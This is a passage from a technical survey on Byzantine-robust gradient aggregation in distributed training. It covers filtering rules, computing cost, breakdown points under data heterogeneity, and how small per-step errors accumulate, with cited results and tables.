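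### How much filtering can still gain

Under an attack with remote vectors that all lie in the same direction, the geometric median ends up about fσ√d/(n − f) from the honest average. In the example, this is 3,510 units, compared with the lower bound of 1,050 for any rule. The ratio is

√(fn/(n − f)),

which is 3.3 here and close to √f whenever corruption is rare. If only one participant is corrupted, the ratio is practically 1, and no filter can improve noticeably on the geometric median's error under this attack.

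This gain is smaller than the factor of 31 found earlier for 1,000 participants with 10 corrupted, which compared worst-case guarantees. On independent Gaussian noise, the geometric median's error is of order ε√d, much lower than the √(εd) in its total-variance guarantee, so a better rule can reduce this error by a factor of only about 3.2.

The filter may not achieve even that. The next table uses the proof above, with a threshold of nine times the honest variance.

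| n = 100, f = 10, d = 1 billion, σ = 1 | Distance |
|---|---|
| Honest average from the true mean | 3,330 |
| Any rule from the honest average, imitation attack | at least 1,050 |
| Geometric median from the honest average, remote attack | 3,510 |
| Filter from the honest average, guaranteed limit | 4,710 |

The filter's guarantee has the right order of magnitude, but its constant is large enough to cancel the advantage when only ten participants are corrupted. A tighter threshold would lower the constant but might remove honest vectors.

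### An experiment with few samples

Anderson and Phillips (2025), in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, tested what happens to filters when the sample-size condition fails. Their standard setting has 500 vectors with 500 coordinates, ten per cent of them corrupted. They measured the distance from the true mean and averaged it over five runs. Besides the medians and the trimmed mean, they tested these rules:

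- A standard spectral filter.
- Quantum entropy scoring, which scores each vector over all the directions of high variance at once instead of one.
- The 2016 rule of Lai, Rao and Vempala.
- A method that adjusts the weights of the vectors by gradient descent to make the largest variance small.

The standard filter failed badly because its threshold was too low. It is designed for honest data with a variance of 1 in every direction, and it keeps removing vectors while the largest sample variance in any direction exceeds 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), which is 1.69 for ten per cent corruption. With as many coordinates as vectors, honest Gaussian data have a largest sample variance of about 4, so the filter keeps removing honest vectors until hardly any are left.

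Anderson and Phillips replaced the threshold with

(1 + √(d/n) + t/√n)²,

where t = 10 makes false alarms very unlikely. The term √(d/n) allows for the extra variance that small samples show by chance, and it vanishes when n is much larger than d. For 500 vectors with 500 coordinates, the new threshold is about 6.

| Rule, d = 500, 10% corrupted | Error, n = 500 | Error, n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
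| Standard filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter with new threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| Quantum entropy scoring | 20.81 | 20.88 |
| Quantum entropy scoring with new threshold | 1.04 | 1.70 |
| Lai, Rao and Vempala | 1.14 | 1.76 |
| Gradient descent on weights | 1.08 | 1.68 |

The formula √(d/(n − f)) predicts an error of 1.05 for the average of the honest vectors when n = 500 and 1.67 when n = 200. The repaired filters thus removed almost all the effect of corruption, leaving only sampling noise. Without the repair, they did far worse than the plain mean. The errors of unrepaired quantum entropy scoring were close to √500 = 22.4, the typical error of a single honest vector.

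In another test, the corrupted vectors formed a tight cluster at a distance of about √d from the true mean, where their length looks normal. The repaired filters again nearly matched the average of the honest vectors, while both medians and the trimmed mean did considerably worse, even with plenty of data. When the adversary could only delete honest vectors, no rule beat the plain mean.

A filter is well suited to these attacks because clustered vectors create a large variance in one direction. None of them is an imitation attack. The tests on artificial data also had at most 25 times as many coordinates as vectors, and the formula for the new threshold is proved only for ratios up to 16. With a hundred participants and a billion parameters, the ratio is ten million.

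Real data caused a different problem. Anderson and Phillips collected 400 sentences in which "field" means farmland and 400 in which it means an area of study. Four language models each turned every use of the word into a vector of 384 to 768 coordinates. The task was to find the average farmland vector after some vectors for the other meaning were mixed in. The repaired spectral filter failed badly on all four models because the farmland vectors did not have the covariance it assumes. Quantum entropy scoring almost matched the average of the farmland vectors alone, but only with an extra rule that stops it after it removes more than twice the expected share of corrupted vectors.

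The server doesn't know the gradients' covariance in advance, so in this respect gradients are more like these word vectors than the artificial data. For a filter used in training, a limit on how many vectors it may remove could therefore matter as much as how it scores them.

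## Does computing time put the best rules out of reach?

The Tukey median takes too long to compute, but spectral filtering can be practical. With a hundred participants and a billion parameters, a server can find the direction of largest variance with about a hundred times the computation of a plain mean. With a hundred thousand participants, the same calculation takes days, and the server needs a faster approximation. Fast rules may be unable to match the accuracy of the best slow ones, but for Gaussian inputs the known gap is only a small factor.

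### The cost of finding the direction of largest variance

Computing the Tukey median is NP-hard when the dimension d can be large, so a method that always found it in polynomial time would also solve a huge class of problems that have no known fast method. *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?* (Hopkins and Li, 2019) points out that this hardness concerns worst-case inputs. Approximations help little, because *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) notes that the known ones get worse as the dimension grows. Even with unlimited computing time, the Tukey median offers no protection when there are fewer participants than parameters.

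A spectral filter needs the direction in which the received vectors vary most. The direct method is to compute the d × d covariance matrix, where d is the number of coordinates, and find its leading eigenvector, which takes about d³ operations. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, estimate that this takes one processor core about 150 seconds for 10,000 coordinates. Because the time grows with the cube of d, a million coordinates would take almost five years.

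With fewer participants than parameters, the server can avoid the large matrix. Let X be the matrix whose n rows are the received vectors minus their average. The covariance matrix is XᵀX/n, while XXᵀ is a much smaller n × n matrix that holds the inner products between the rows. If w is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue μ, then

XᵀX(Xᵀw) = Xᵀ(XXᵀw) = μ(Xᵀw),

so Xᵀw is an eigenvector of XᵀX with the same eigenvalue. The direction of largest variance is therefore a weighted sum of the centred vectors, with the entries of w as weights. The filter doesn't even have to compute this sum. The projections of the vectors onto Xᵀw are the entries of XXᵀw, which equals μw, so the vectors that stand out most are those with the largest entries in w, ignoring signs.

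The n² inner products take about d multiplications each, or n²d in total. The server computes them only once. When the filter removes a vector, the server deletes one row and one column from the n × n matrix of inner products and recentres it, so the computing time of later rounds doesn't depend on d. The next table assumes a machine that performs 10¹³ operations per second, roughly the speed of one graphics processor.

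| Calculation, d = 1 billion | n = 100 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean, nd | 10¹¹ operations, 0.01 seconds | 10¹⁴ operations, 10 seconds |
| Inner products, n²d | 10¹³ operations, 1 second | 10¹⁹ operations, 12 days |
| Eigenvector of the d × d matrix, d³ | 10²⁷ operations, 3 million years | 10²⁷ operations, 3 million years |

One second per round adds little to the time needed to train a model of this size. Twelve days per round would slow training substantially, and even a thousand such machines would need about 17 minutes per round. Memory need not limit the computation of inner products, because the server can load a few thousand coordinates of the vectors at a time, compute the inner products of those pieces, and add up the results.

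### What filtering in blocks gives up

Choudhary and colleagues describe implementations that split the vectors more harmfully, into blocks of about 1,000 coordinates, then filter each block separately and join the resulting averages. For blocks of fixed size, the worst-case error is again of order σ√(εd), where σ² is the largest variance of the honest vectors in any direction. Filtering whole vectors keeps the worst-case error to order σ√ε.

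Errors in separate blocks combine as the coordinate-wise median's errors in separate coordinates do, so if each of c blocks can be off by e, the whole vector can be off by e√c. Small shifts in many blocks also amount to one large shift of the whole vector, which adds c times as much variance as the shift in any one block. A filter on whole vectors can detect this variance, but a filter on a single block measures only a small part of it, which may stay below the threshold.

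Splitting a billion parameters into blocks of 1,000 coordinates gives a million blocks, so the total error can be 1,000 times the error in one block. Bigger blocks reduce this factor but take more time. In tests on a model with about 262,000 parameters, Lee and colleagues measured 35 seconds per training step with blocks of 1,000 coordinates and 263 seconds with blocks of 5,000.

The loss is much smaller when there are few participants. If every block has a suitable threshold, each block's squared error is at most κ times its largest directional variance, and so at most κ times its total variance. Summed over all blocks, the squared error is at most κ times the total variance of the whole vectors. This total variance is at most n − f − 1 times the vectors' largest directional variance. With 100 participants, 10 of them corrupted, filtering in blocks therefore weakens the error guarantee by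 a factor of at most √89, or about 9.4.

The factor is even smaller for independent noise. The largest directional variance of 90 honest vectors is about 19 times the noise variance in a block of 1,000 coordinates, and about 11 million times the noise variance across all billion coordinates. The total over a million blocks is about 19 million times the noise variance, so the guarantee on the error gets only about 30 per cent worse. The factor of 1,000 applies when the largest directional variance is about the same in a block as in the whole vector. For independent noise, this requires far more participants than parameters.

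### Must a robust rule find this direction?

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental to robust averaging. They construct inputs in which the honest vectors are Gaussian and the corrupted vectors lie along two perpendicular directions, so the direction of largest variance is close to the difference between those two. If a rule's error does not grow with d, subtracting its output from the plain mean gives a vector that points towards the corrupted vectors and so identifies them. Two perpendicular corrupted vectors then give the direction of largest variance. Apart from running the robust rule, these steps take time roughly proportional to the size of the input, so a fast robust rule would also give a fast way to find the direction of largest variance for these inputs.

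This reduction does not prove that fast robust rules are impossible. It covers only the constructed inputs, and it would rule out fast rules only if the direction were hard to find in those inputs. Choudhary and colleagues say they know of no faster method, which does not prove that none exists.

Power iteration, a standard method, looks fast on these inputs. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the covariance matrix, which stretches the vector most along the direction of largest variance. The server can multiply by X and then by Xᵀ without forming the covariance matrix, so each step takes about 2 × n × d operations. In the constructed inputs, the second-largest variance is 1 − ε times the largest, apart from sampling noise. With ten per cent corruption, a hundred steps shrink the component along the direction of second-largest variance by a factor of about 38,000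 relative to the component along the direction of largest variance.

### Rules that run in near-linear time

A near-linear-time rule takes time proportional to nd, the size of the input, apart from logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on ε. Cheng and colleagues published one in 2018. It starts with a guess for the mean and looks for weights on the inputs that make their spread around the guess small in every direction, without giving any input much more than an equal share of the weight. If the guess is good, such weights exist, and the weighted average is an accurate estimate. If the guess is poor, no permitted weights make the spread small, and the failed search yields a new guess that is closer to the mean by a constant factor.

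The rule tolerates any corrupted share below one third. If the honest inputs have bounded variance and there are about (d log d)/ε inputs, its error is of order σ√ε, which is the best possible. But Choudhary and colleagues give its running time as nd/ε⁶, which at ten per cent corruption is a million times that of a plain mean. They also know of no solver that could handle its optimization step for large d.

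Diakonikolas and Kane describe a near-linear rule from 2019 that builds on filtering instead. Lee and colleagues nevertheless present RandEigen, their 2025 rule, as the first to combine near-linear time with a near-optimal error bound. What sets RandEigen apart is that it is simple to run and needs no estimate of the honest variance. It works as follows:

1. Multiply all vectors by one random matrix, which shortens them to k = log(d)/0.01 coordinates. Distances between vectors change by only about 10 per cent, with high probability.
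2. Find the direction of largest variance of the short vectors by power iteration.
3. Remove short vectors as an ordinary spectral filter would, along with the matching long vectors.
4. Repeat until the largest variance changes by less than one part in 100,000 between rounds, or until a limit on removals or rounds applies. Return the average of the remaining long vectors.

For a billion parameters, k is about 2,070. The first step takes ndk operations, so it is faster than computing the exact inner products only when there are more than about 2,070 participants. On the machine assumed earlier, the first step takes 21 seconds for 100 participants, while the exact inner products take one second. For 100,000 participants, it takes about six hours, compared with 12 days for the exact inner products.

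When up to one twelfth of the inputs are corrupted, RandEigen has the same loose error bound as the threshold-free filter described earlier. In experiments, Lee and colleagues found that RandEigen worked with 20 per cent of inputs corrupted, and they report similar results up to 33 per cent.

In a test on an image classifier with 100 participants and about 262,000 parameters, RandEigen took 2.1 to 2.8 seconds per training step, and filtering in blocks took 32 to 42 seconds. Computing the exact inner products would require only about 2.6 billion multiplications, which should take well under a second. At this scale, a server could filter whole vectors without blocks or random projection.

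The times for 20 participants and a language model with 134 million parameters are harder to interpret. Two of the reported times for filtering in blocks match those for the image classifier to the hundredth of a second, although the language model has about 500 times as many parameters.

Lee and colleagues also tested corruption designed to defeat filtering in blocks. With 20 per cent of the participants corrupted, a classifier of handwritten digits reached 93.4 per cent accuracy with RandEigen and 9.8 per cent with the older filter. RandEigen replaced both the blocks and the fixed threshold, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from using whole vectors.

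### Accuracy that fast rules may not reach

For Gaussian inputs with a fraction ε corrupted, the lowest achievable error is of order ε, but polynomial-time filters achieve only order ε√log(1/ε). Ignoring constants, the filters' error is larger by a factor of about 1.5 at ten per cent corruption, 2.1 at one per cent and 3.7 at one in a million.

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) gives evidence that no polynomial-time rule can close this gap. Its theorem covers statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual inputs. They can obtain the average of any bounded function over the input distribution, accurate to within a set tolerance. Many standard methods, including spectral filtering, can work from such averages alone.

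The proof places the corruption along one unknown direction. The honest mean lies slightly off centre in that direction, and the corrupted inputs cancel the effect on the average, the variance and several higher moments. In every perpendicular direction, the inputs look like Gaussian noise, so a filter that checks variances finds nothing unusual. If the first m moments match, an algorithm has to estimate about d^(m+1) moments of order m+1 or search for the hidden direction. Testing a random direction almost never reveals the hidden one.

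An error of order ε therefore requires a running time of at least d raised to a power of order (log(1/ε))^(1/4). This power grows without limit as ε shrinks, so no fixed polynomial in d is enough for every ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that achieves this optimal order of error, with a running time of d raised to a power of order √log(1/ε).

The lower bound assumes that the adversary can remove honest inputs of its choice as well as add corrupted ones. If it can only add inputs, a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve an error of order ε. Distributed training is closer to this easier case when the attacker controls a fixed group of participants and cannot suppress the others. But the easier case also assumes that the corrupted inputs do not depend on the honest ones, which may not hold if the attacker can observe the honest inputs.

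The gap may be wider when honest inputs are not Gaussian but have bounded fourth moments. Exponential-time rules then achieve an error of order ε^(3/4), whereas no known polynomial-time rule beats √ε without further assumptions. The difficulty is that nobody knows how to find the direction with the largest fourth moment quickly, although a server can quickly find the direction with the largest variance.

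Hopkins and Li connect this difficulty to the small-set expansion problem, which is to decide whether a network contains a small group of nodes with few links to the rest. Many computer scientists conjecture that this problem is NP-hard. If it is, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably tell inputs with well-behaved moments from inputs with a very large fourth moment in some direction. Existing methods for improving on √ε rely on this check. A new method might not need it, so this result alone does not rule out a faster way to improve accuracy.

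Hopkins and Li also prove a result directly about robust averaging, for distributions whose mean moves only a little when any share ε of the probability is removed. A polynomial-time rule that used this property to beat √ε would refute a stronger form of the conjecture, unless P = NP. They call this form nonstandard, so the result is weaker evidence than one based on the original conjecture would be.

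Hopkins and Li explain that statistical-query bounds cannot settle the case of bounded moments, because a known algorithm needs only polynomially many queries. The algorithm then takes exponential time to process the answers, but these bounds do not count that time.

The next table compares the errors at one per cent corruption, with constants left out and a noise level of 1.

| Assumption about honest inputs | Best possible error | Best known error in polynomial time | Ratio |
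|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded variance | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Bounded fourth moments | 0.032 | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian, adversary can also remove inputs | 0.010 | 0.021 | 2.1 |

So a designer who assumes only bounded variance loses at most a constant factor by choosing a fast rule. The other two gaps matter only when there are enough participants to make sampling noise smaller than these errors. With 100 participants and a billion parameters, sampling noise is so much larger that closing either gap would make no noticeable difference.

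## How much do differences between honest participants' data lower the tolerable share?

Differences between honest participants' data can lower the breakdown point of training well below one half. The drop depends on how quickly the honest gradients move apart as their average grows. If B² measures this rate, no training algorithm, with or without an aggregation rule, can guarantee a bounded error once the corrupted share reaches 1/(2 + B²), which is one quarter for B² = 2.

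### When honest gradients differ by a limited amount

Training should minimize the average loss of the honest participants, called the honest loss below. Let gᵢ(θ) be the gradient that honest participant i computes on all its data, and g(θ) the average of these gradients. The simplest model of heterogeneity assumes that some number G satisfies

average of ‖gᵢ(θ) − g(θ)‖² ≤ G² for every θ.

The left-hand side is the total variance of the honest gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2022) proved that an error of order (f/n)G² is unavoidable under this assumption. The error is the squared length of g(θ) at the final model.

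The floor for averaging also applies to learning because of the earlier problem in which each participant's loss is the squared distance between θ and its own vector. The honest participants' gradients in that problem differ by the same amounts at every θ, so they satisfy the assumption.

Karimireddy and colleagues also measured how much such differences hurt the common rules. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits in two tests. The first used 20 honest participants and data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The second used 25 participants and balanced data, with five corrupted participants all copying the same honest one. The server cannot filter out this "mimic" attack, which gives the copied participant's data too much weight.

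| Rule, accuracy in per cent | No corruption, similar data | No corruption, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 92.9 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 91.5 |

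Centred clipping caps each input's distance from a starting guess and then averages the results. It held up well here, but the server has to choose the cap, and a good choice depends on how much the honest inputs differ. Krum and both medians lost accuracy even without corruption, because their outputs stay close to the majority's inputs and leave out what participants with unusual data contribute. The plain mean did well only because the corrupted participants in this attack send ordinary vectors.

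### Why a fixed limit is unrealistic

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that even for least-squares regression, no fixed G² bounds the variance of the honest participants' gradients for all θ. Suppose a model predicts θx for an input x, with loss ½(θx − y)². One honest participant holds the single data point x = 1, y = 0, so its loss is ½θ² and its gradient is θ. Another holds x = 0, y = 1. The model predicts 0 for this point whatever θ is, so the second participant's gradient is 0. The average gradient is θ/2 and the variance is θ²/4, which exceeds any fixed G² once θ is large enough.

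They therefore use a weaker condition called (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity:

average of ‖gᵢ(θ) − g(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g(θ)‖² for every θ.

At the minimum of the honest loss, g(θ) is zero, so G² must be at least as large as the disagreement there. The B² term allows more disagreement elsewhere. The regression example satisfies the condition with G = 0 and B² = 1, because the variance θ²/4 equals the squared average gradient at every θ.

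If a share p of the honest participants all send the same gradient a and the rest send zero, the average is pa and the variance is p(1 − p)‖a‖², so B² = (1 − p)/p. When B² is large, a small minority of honest participants can therefore supply the whole gradient.

| B² | Smallest share of honest participants that may supply the whole gradient | Breakdown point 1/(2 + B²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 50% |
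| 1 | 1/2 | 33% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 25% |
| 8 | 1/9 | 10% |

### Why the breakdown point falls

Allouah and colleagues prove the limit with a two-scenario argument about loss functions instead of vectors. They divide the n participants into three groups:

- f participants have the loss (α/2)‖θ − z‖², which is lowest at z.
- n − 2f participants have the loss ‖θ‖²/(2K), which is nearly flat when K is large.
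- f participants have the loss (α/2)‖θ‖², which is lowest at 0.

Even a server that knows all n loss functions can't tell whether the corrupted participants are those whose loss is lowest at z or those whose loss is lowest at 0.

Suppose 5 of 20 participants are corrupted and B² = 2. Suppose also that the ten participants in the middle group have flat losses, perhaps because θ concerns a language that does not occur in their data. Five others have losses minimized at θ = 0, and the remaining five at θ = z. In either scenario, 5 of the 15 honest participants supply the whole gradient, which is exactly the one third that B² = 2 allows. The condition holds with G = 0 however far z is from 0, so the server's error has no limit.

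This is the earlier argument with two equal clusters, except that ten honest participants have no preference and can't help the server decide. In general, the corrupted participants can match the honest minority when

f = (n − f)/(1 + B²), or f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

With a larger corrupted share, the same losses more than satisfy the condition. In the published proof, K is finite and z moves further away as K grows, but completely flat losses give the same threshold with less algebra.

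An honest majority among all participants is therefore not enough. For a parameter that matters to only a few honest participants, the corrupted ones need to outnumber only those few. However, the theorem shows only that there is a set of losses with a given B² on which every algorithm fails at this share, so other problems with the same B² may be easier.

### The error floor below the breakdown point

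For smaller corrupted shares, Allouah and colleagues prove that any algorithm can end with a loss above the honest minimum by at least

(1/(8μ)) · fG² / (n − (2 + B²)f).

Here μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the honest loss. When the curvature is small, even a model with a small gradient can be far from the minimum.

The case n = 20, f = 4, B² = 2, with G = μ = 1, shows where this comes from. Completely flat losses would now violate the condition, because 4 of the 16 honest participants would supply the whole gradient and B² would have to be 3. The twelve participants in the middle therefore need some curvature. The proof's choice of constants gives these losses:

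- Four participants have the loss (3/2)(θ − 4/3)².
- Twelve participants have the loss θ²/6.
- Four participants have the loss (3/2)θ².

If the four who want 4/3 are honest, the average honest gradient is θ − 1 and the best model is θ = 1. The variance of the honest gradients is (4/3)θ² − 4θ + 3, while the condition allows 1 + 2(θ − 1)² = 2θ² − 4θ + 3, which is never smaller. If the four who want 0 are honest instead, the best model is θ = 0. Any output is at least ½ away from one of these two models. The honest loss has curvature 1 in both scenarios, so in at least one of them the excess loss is at least ½ · (½)² = 0.125, which is also the value the formula gives.

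| Corrupted participants f (n = 20) | Floor with B² = 0 | Floor with B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.016 G²/μ | 0.021 G²/μ |
| 4 | 0.042 G²/μ | 0.125 G²/μ |
| 5 | 0.063 G²/μ | unbounded |

With two corrupted participants, B² hardly matters. With four, it triples the floor, and a fifth removes any limit on the error.

A symmetric version of the proof raises the lower bound by a factor of four. If the last four participants have the loss (3/2)(θ + 4/3)² instead, the candidate models are 1 and −1, and the server's best output is 0, with an excess loss of 0.5. Allouah and colleagues don't use this version, but it removes the constant-factor gap between their lower bound and the best possible guarantee of the kind derived below.

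The floor disappears when G = 0, which means that one model is best for every honest participant. Karimireddy and colleagues showed that training can then reach the exact minimum despite corruption. Their proof requires the corrupted share to be at most order 1/B², and some such limit is necessary by the breakdown theorem.

### The same threshold from the convergence bounds

The threshold also follows from analysing gradient descent with an (f, κ)-robust rule. By the definition of κ, the squared error of the aggregated gradient in each round is at most

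κG² + κB²‖g(θ)‖².

Suppose the learning rate is 1/L, where L is the largest curvature of the honest loss. Allouah and colleagues show that one step then lowers the loss by at least

(1/(2L)) · [(1 − κB²)‖g(θ)‖² − κG²].

If κB² is below 1, the loss keeps falling while the squared gradient norm exceeds κG²/(1 − κB²). If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as large as the gradient and cancel the step, so this argument does not guarantee progress.

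The example with inputs of zeros and ones showed that no rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). At this value, the condition κB² < 1 becomes fB² < n − 2f, or f/n < 1/(2 + B²). The remaining squared gradient is then fG²/(n − (2 + B²)f), which exactly matches the symmetric lower bound.

Allouah and colleagues know of no rule that achieves this smallest κ. Several rules come within a constant factor of it, some with the help of the mixing step described earlier. The extra factor adds little error when corruption is rare, but it lowers the corrupted share that the guarantee covers. The next table applies the condition κB² < 1, with B² = 2, to the published coefficients.

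| Rule, B² = 2 | Largest corrupted share covered | Corrupted participants covered, n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for every algorithm | below 25% | 4 |
| Huber-based rule | below 14.3% | 2 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | below 6.7% | 1 |
| Krum, geometric or coordinate-wise median | none | 0 |

Sharper proofs could improve some of these rows, but κ is always at least 1/3 for both medians and Krum, so this argument can't cover them in general when B² is 3 or more.

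Heterogeneity also slows training. The bound on the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κB²), so it triples when κB² is 2/3. Allouah and colleagues saw a slowdown in experiments too, but leave open whether it is unavoidable.

Faster training methods tolerate even less corruption. Accelerated methods reuse earlier steps to cut the number of rounds from order L/μ to order √(L/μ). In the worst case, B² is of order L/μ, so ordinary gradient descent tolerates a corrupted share of order μ/L. The guarantee for the accelerated method in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* covers only a share of order (μ/L)^1.5. For L/μ = 100, these shares are about 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, ignoring constants.

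### What happened in experiments

Allouah and colleagues looked for the lower breakdown point by training a logistic regression on a tenth of the MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each of ten honest participants held images of a single digit, and between one and nine corrupted participants sent gradients with the sign reversed. The server ran 500 steps with mixing, followed by the trimmed mean, Krum or one of two medians. All four combinations failed to converge once more than a quarter of the participants were corrupted. The threshold can't be located more precisely because the experiment didn't test any share between 23 per cent (three corrupted participants) and 29 per cent (four).

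Allouah and colleagues present their theorem as the first formal justification for this failure, but their experiment doesn't test the formula 1/(2 + B²), and they report no value of B² for it. Logistic regression also satisfies the older condition with B = 0. Each participant's gradient is an average of pixel vectors multiplied by prediction errors between −1 and 1, so its length is bounded, and the regularization term is the same for everyone. A fixed G can therefore bound the differences between participants' gradients, and the theorem then puts the breakdown point at one half. The failure above one quarter must be a large but finite error, or a weakness of these rules, rather than the unbounded error in the proof.

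Their regression experiment, which has no fixed G, is a better fit to the theory. Of the ten participants, seven were honest and held one data point each, and three were corrupted. Training with mixing and the trimmed mean still converged under four different attacks, which the older theory could not explain. In a larger version with 20 honest participants, the measured errors followed the shape of the predicted bound as corruption increased. But when more than a quarter of the participants were corrupted, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training and so was uninformative. Allouah and colleagues attribute this to loose constants in the proof.

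### A limit on what the definition can prove

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the analysis to stochastic gradient descent, in which participants compute gradients from small random samples. If sampling adds noise of total variance σ² to each honest gradient, the squared gradient that remains after long training is of order

κ(G² + σ²)/(1 − κB²).

If each honest participant sends momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, the σ² term disappears but the G² term stays, because averaging over time removes random noise but not lasting differences between data sets.

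The guarantee for momentum is much narrower than this expression suggests, because the proof requires κB² < 1/56. When B² = 2, the guarantee covers a corrupted share of at most 0.9 per cent, even for a rule with the smallest possible κ. Ruan and colleagues relax the condition to κB² < 1/28 when the learning rate is constant, and they chose some constants for simplicity.

They also prove matching lower bounds, but of a different kind from the two-scenario limit. Their construction has two honest participants, no corrupted ones and a rule that errs on purpose. The rule computes the honest average and subtracts √κ times the standard deviation of the honest gradients, the largest error that (f, κ)-robustness permits. The two losses are

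(μ + δ)θ²/2 + cθ and (μ − δ)θ²/2 − cθ.

Their average is μθ²/2, which is lowest at 0. The two gradients are μθ ± (δθ + c), so the rule can return

μθ − √κ(δθ + c).

This is the exact gradient of a different loss, whose minimum is at √κc/(μ − √κδ). Training goes there instead of to 0.

The constants in the proof don't give the full result, because the bound they produce stays finite as κB² approaches 1. Setting δ = √κB²μ and c² = (1 − κB²)G² fixes this and makes the final squared gradient exactly κG²/(1 − κB²). For example, with κ = 1/3, B² = 2 and G = μ = 1, training stops at θ = 1. The honest gradients there are about 2.73 and −0.73, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of √3, so the rule may subtract 1 from this average and return 0.

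The example shows that a proof which uses only the value of κ can't guarantee a smaller error. It doesn't show that the trimmed mean or a filter would do as badly, and no real server would use the rule in the example. For the trimmed mean with n = 20, f = 1 and B² = 2, the published κ is 0.35, so such a proof can't guarantee a squared gradient below 1.19G². The symmetric floor for every algorithm is 0.063G², about 19 times lower. Finding where the trimmed mean lies between these values would require a sharper κ or a direct analysis of the trimmed mean.

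Ruan and colleagues found the predicted difference between noise and heterogeneity in experiments with 17 participants and the MNIST digits. When participants had similar data and used very small samples, momentum brought the accuracy of training without attackers close to that of plain averaging. When their data were very different and the samples were larger, momentum made little difference, and accuracy remained below that of plain averaging.

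### Whether G and B grow with the model

None of these formulas depends on the number of parameters d. The two-scenario proof again uses only gradients on a line, so the breakdown point and the floor hold in every dimension and for both measures of scatter. A larger model can still be harder to protect if its G or B is larger.

G² grows in proportion to d in the case described earlier, where honest participants disagree by a fixed amount in every parameter. But unless participants give different answers to the same question, a larger model may fit everyone's data at once, which would bring G to zero.

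B² compares two sums over the parameters: the variance of gradients across honest participants and the squared average gradient. If adding parameters increases both sums at the same rate, B² doesn't change. It rises if the new parameters matter only to small groups of participants, because the variance then grows faster than the squared average gradient.

For convex losses, *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives the bound B² ≤ 2Δ²/μ², where Δ is the largest difference in curvature between two honest participants' losses. If all participants draw m examples from the same distribution, Δ is of order L√(log(d)/m). Ignoring constants, with L/μ = 100 and a million examples each, B² is about 0.28 for a million parameters and 0.55 for 10¹², so the breakdown point would fall only from 44 to 39 per cent. This assumes that L/μ stays the same as the model grows. Neither convexity nor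 a common distribution is realistic for large neural networks trained on many people's data.

Allouah and colleagues estimated G and B for their digit classifier by computing gradients at 101 points on a line between the trained model and a distant one. Many pairs fit the same gradients, because a larger B allows a smaller G, and they chose the pair with the lowest error bound. They excluded every B² above (n − 2f)/f from the search, so the estimate could not place the classifier beyond its breakdown point. The estimate also covers only one small model, so it doesn't show how G and B change with model size.

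## How can an error that is bounded at every step still spoil the trained model?

A robust rule limits the error of each update, but training consists of thousands of updates. Small errors that keep pointing in the same direction add up and can move the model far from the best one. In a model with many parameters, a bounded error can also cancel the true gradient, so training can stop at a model the attacker has chosen. Momentum prevents errors from adding up when they are hidden in sampling noise, but it doesn't help when the honest inputs differ in ways that last from round to round.

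### How small errors add up

Take a model with one parameter θ, whose honest loss μθ²/2 is lowest at θ = 0. The true gradient is μθ. Suppose the aggregated gradient is too low by the same amount b in every round. The error then pushes θ up by γb per round, where γ is the learning rate, and the true gradient pulls it back by γμθ. The two balance at θ = b/μ.

With b = 0.1, μ = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the error moves the model by only 0.01 per round, but the model ends up 10 units from the best value. A lower learning rate doesn't help, because the smaller steps accumulate over more rounds. Random noise is less harmful because its positive and negative errors largely cancel, and a lower learning rate shrinks what is left.

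Two attacks published in 2019 and 2020 exploit this by shifting the corrupted gradients so slightly that the noise in the honest gradients hides the shift. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) explain why such attacks work and point out that a lasting bias can arise without an attacker. For example, if honest gradients follow the density 3/x⁴ for x ≥ 1, their mean is 1.5 and their median is about 1.26. A server that uses the median is off by about 0.24 in every round, however many participants it has.

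This effect appeared when a classifier of handwritten digits was trained with 16 honest participants and no corrupted ones. Each digit was half as common as the one before, and each gradient came from a single image. Rules based on medians reached only 75 per cent accuracy, which is the share of the images that showed the two most common digits. The trimmed mean and centred clipping didn't have this limit.

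### Why a rule without memory cannot recover

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that a server cannot reach the best model if it ignores which participant sent which vector in earlier rounds. Their theorem covers every algorithm whose result stays the same when someone shuffles the participants' names separately in each round. Gradient descent with any of the common rules (a median, the trimmed mean, Krum or Bulyan) has this property.

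The proof is a two-scenario argument. Suppose there are 1,000 participants, of whom up to 100 may be corrupted, and compare these scenarios:

- All participants are honest. Each gradient is μθ − 7.75σ with probability 1/60 and μθ otherwise.
- Every honest gradient is μθ. In each round, some of the corrupted participants send μθ − 7.75σ, in numbers that match the other scenario.

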